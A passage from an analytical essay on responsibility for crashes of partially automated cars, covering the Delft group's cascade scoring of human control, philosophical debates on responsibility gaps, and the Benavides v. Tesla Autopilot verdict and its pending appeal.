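4. understanding one's own moral responsibility for what it does

For each aspect, only the highest score of any agent counts. The assessor then works down the list, keeping the lowest score so far. The Delft group applied this to a car that either a person or the automation can drive, and published scores of 5, 4, 2 and 2. The last two columns show the results if some of those scores improved.

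| Aspect | Published score | Result so far | If only the last score rose to 5 | If the last two rose to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational control | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Human involvement | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Understanding the system | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Understanding one's responsibility | 2 | **2** | **2** | **4** |

The car gets 2 out of 5. A manufacturer can't improve this result by raising only the last score, for example by reminding drivers that they are responsible, because a driver who fully accepts the blame still doesn't understand the system. This is a strength of the method, since adding up the scores would let a good disclaimer make up for poor understanding. But the scores are subjective, and comparing them assumes that a 2 for understanding the system is as bad as a 2 for understanding one's responsibility.

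Taking the highest score across different people creates a more serious problem. Suppose a driver knows she will get the blame but understands little about her car, while an engineer understands the car but assumes that drivers carry all the blame.

| | Understanding the system | Understanding one's responsibility | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Engineer | 5 | 1 | 1 |
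| Highest score in each column | 5 | 4 | 4 |

If the first two aspects score 5 and 4, the cascade gives this car 4 out of 5, although neither person scores more than 1 on both kinds of understanding. The cascade in effect counts the engineer's knowledge as the driver's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's original condition rules this out because it requires the same person to have both kinds of understanding.

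An assessor could avoid the problem by taking the lower of each person's scores on the last two aspects, then using the highest of these. This result can never be higher than the cascade's, so the published case would still get no more than 2. A good result could still depend on an engineer who is asleep at home, so for tasks that must happen within seconds, the assessor should count only people who can act in time.

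The Delft group applied a stricter test to real crashes. *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) analysed the Tempe crash and two Tesla crashes, one into a lorry's trailer in Florida in 2016 and one into a parked police car in California in 2018. Calvert and colleagues argued that the drivers could be expected to know that others might blame them, but probably could not supervise the system well enough. The designers knew that their systems had limits, but their companies used disclaimers to protect themselves from blame. The paper concluded that nobody met the tracing condition. Taking the highest score for each aspect might have given a good result, because it would have combined the drivers' sense of responsibility with the designers' knowledge.

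Their evidence about the people involved is thin. They chose crashes in which no driver intervened in time, and treated that failure, along with general research on monitoring, as a sign that the drivers were unable to intervene. But a capable driver who chooses to watch television also fails to intervene. The disclaimers show how companies defend themselves, but an engineer may feel responsible for a design regardless of the disclaimers in its manual.

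### Whether responsibility gaps exist

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004. People can fairly be blamed for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it to some degree. If the machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its makers and users may no longer be able to do either.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci later distinguished four responsibility gaps, which Calvert and colleagues summarise. In a culpability gap, nobody can legitimately be blamed for the harm. In a moral accountability gap, people can't make sense of their own behaviour or explain it to each other, as when a driver can't say why her car changed lanes. In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an explanation for a public agency's decision, such as its approval of a car. In an active responsibility gap, designers and users are not aware, capable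 or motivated enough to meet their obligations.

Some philosophers deny that automation creates a new problem. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare autonomous weapons with other engineered products, such as bridges, for which society already decides how much risk to tolerate. If a product exceeds that risk, the people who designed or approved it can be held responsible, but if it stays within a justified limit, it may cause harm without anyone deserving blame. Daniel Tigard argues that existing moral practices are flexible enough for people to find someone to answer for what a machine does. John Danaher accepts that there are gaps but thinks some may be welcome, because they spare people the burden of tragic choices. Calvert and colleagues reply to Danaher that the world does not currently work without human responsibility, least of all in traffic.

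The critics have a good case about today's partially automated cars. Ford deliberately designed the Mach-E's cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at high speed, so Ford could predict that the car might hit one if the driver was not looking. Nothing the car had learned by itself made it impossible to blame anyone. The difficulty was dividing the blame between Ford, which knew the limit, and a driver who was not looking, and courts have long experience of doing that.

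An active responsibility gap is harder to dismiss because it exists before any crash. Although a court can always name someone to pay after a death, there may have been no one who was able and motivated to prevent it.

### Who should answer for a crash

One position is that drivers remain answerable because they accepted the task. They choose to switch the system on, despite instructions in the manual and on the screen that they must supervise it. This argument is strong against a driver who is reading a text message, but weaker against one who tries to supervise and does it badly, because accepting a task does not make a person able to do it. She can still be to blame if she had reason to know she would fail. A driver whose car has repeatedly locked her out of the system for inattention has such a reason, but most new owners have had no comparable warning.

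Others hold that manufacturers should be responsible for misuse they can foresee. A company knows things about drivers as a group that no single driver knows. Suppose 100,000 owners each come upon one stopped car a year that their system ignores, and one in 1,000 is looking away at the time. Each of the 100 drivers who crash could have looked up. The manufacturer can't tell which owners they will be, but it can predict roughly how many will crash and change the design. So the drivers' fault doesn't settle whether the manufacturer is also at fault. The main difficulty is deciding how much misuse a company must design for, since it can't prevent all of it.

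The Delft group favours sharing responsibility among those involved, who can include designers, drivers and the authorities that approve vehicles. This fits most crashes, which have several causes. But if everyone has a share, each may expect someone else to act. Uber's managers, for instance, seldom checked the recordings of their operators. Each share of responsibility has to come with a specific duty, such as checking a sample of recordings every day.

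### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida lawsuit has put these positions before a jury. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on went through a T-junction in Key Largo at about 62 mph while its driver reached for a phone he had dropped. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that, unlike in earlier Autopilot cases, the victim was a third party. She had not agreed to supervise the car, so the driver's agreement to do so can't settle what Tesla owed her.

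According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the driver testified that he understood that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that he had to stay in control, and that the car would not stop at signs or traffic lights. But he wrongly thought that, with Autopilot on, it would stop for a parked car. If he had looked up, he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about eleven seconds at 62 mph.

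Tesla had given the driver several warnings. The manual, which he may not have read, said that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was only for attentive drivers on highways and limited-access roads. Each time he switched Autosteer on, a message told him to keep his hands on the wheel. He had pressed the accelerator to exceed the system's 45 mph limit for that road, and about a minute before the crash, a visual alert warned him that the cruise control would not brake. The car kept steering and detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither braked nor sounded an alarm. Autopilot switched off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the crash, when the car was about 46 metres away.

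In three months of ownership, the driver had also received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locked him out for inattentive driving. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. According to the court's account, Tesla recorded this misuse but did not give him more training or significantly restrict his use of the system. The strikeouts gave the driver good reason to know that he was supervising badly, and gave Tesla reason to expect that he would.

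In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom let the claims of defective design and failure to warn go to trial, but dismissed those of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. According to Stempel (2025), she found that the driver's admission that he had not been driving safely did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. His false belief therefore helped the plaintiffs, as evidence that the design had contributed to the crash. The failure-to-warn claim survived partly because drivers might find it hard to learn the risks from a manual on the car's touchscreen.

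In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the damages as $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The jury put most of the responsibility on the driver, who had settled a separate suit by the plaintiffs, according to Fortune (2025). The jury also found the car's design defective and its warnings inadequate. In a motion that month, Tesla argued that the driver was the sole cause and that it had no duty to warn. Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence more than supported it.

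The jury's 33% figure divides legal liability. It doesn't measure control, and it doesn't divide moral blame, because two people can each be fully to blame for the same death. It also doesn't show how much weight the jury gave to the strikeouts, the manual or the missing alarm. Fortune reports that lawsuits over Tesla crashes often end in dismissal or settlement, so one verdict is weak evidence of how other juries would decide.

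### The appeal

Tesla has appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade groups joined, argues for reversal. The plaintiffs had argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot on that road, used a camera to check the driver's attention, and braked automatically for hazards outside its lane. The brief replies that these features were not standard in 2019 and that Florida law judges a product by the technology of its time. It adds that braking for objects beside the road could cause false alarms and rear-end collisions.

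The objection applies most strongly to the braking. The other two features were unusual but feasible, because General Motors had been selling Super Cruise with a driver-facing camera and a restriction to mapped highways since 2017. It is less certain that they would have prevented this crash. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that the driver might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot, and that blocking Autopilot would not have stopped him from accelerating. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without any automation.

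Florida courts can also ask whether a product was as safe as ordinary buyers would expect when used as intended or in other ways its maker could reasonably foresee. The brief argues that consumers knew they had to monitor Autopilot and would not expect the car to take back control while they were steering and accelerating. Surveys raise doubts about the first claim, since nearly half of the drivers asked about the name "Autopilot" thought hands-off driving would be safe. The claim about taking back control is more convincing, because drivers of ordinary cars also override cruise control with the accelerator. But this car kept steering when it would no longer brake, which is easy to misunderstand.

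According to the brief, a manufacturer also need not warn people of an obvious danger such as distracted driving. The danger of distraction is obvious, but a driver might not expect a car that can detect a parked vehicle to drive into it. Knowing this might have stopped the driver from reaching for the phone, though nobody can establish that afterwards. It could not have helped him once he was looking at the floor.

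Pressing the accelerator also played a part in a later fatal crash in Texas, where a Tesla Model 3 hit a family's home. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the pedal all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. To judge his responsibility, a court would also need to know whether he meant to press the accelerator and what he thought the car would do.

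Tesla's supporters also object to the punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury blamed the driver most. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict or order a new trial. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they ask it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

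The Chamber of Commerce warns that such verdicts will make manufacturers abandon safety technology for fear of having to add more. Manufacturers could also respond by acting on the data they already collect, for example by suspending Autopilot for a driver with 23 strikeouts until he completes training. Liability would then give designers a reason to see themselves as answerable, which Calvert and colleagues found missing in 2020. Liability would not improve drivers' understanding unless manufacturers also changed what drivers see, learn and practise.
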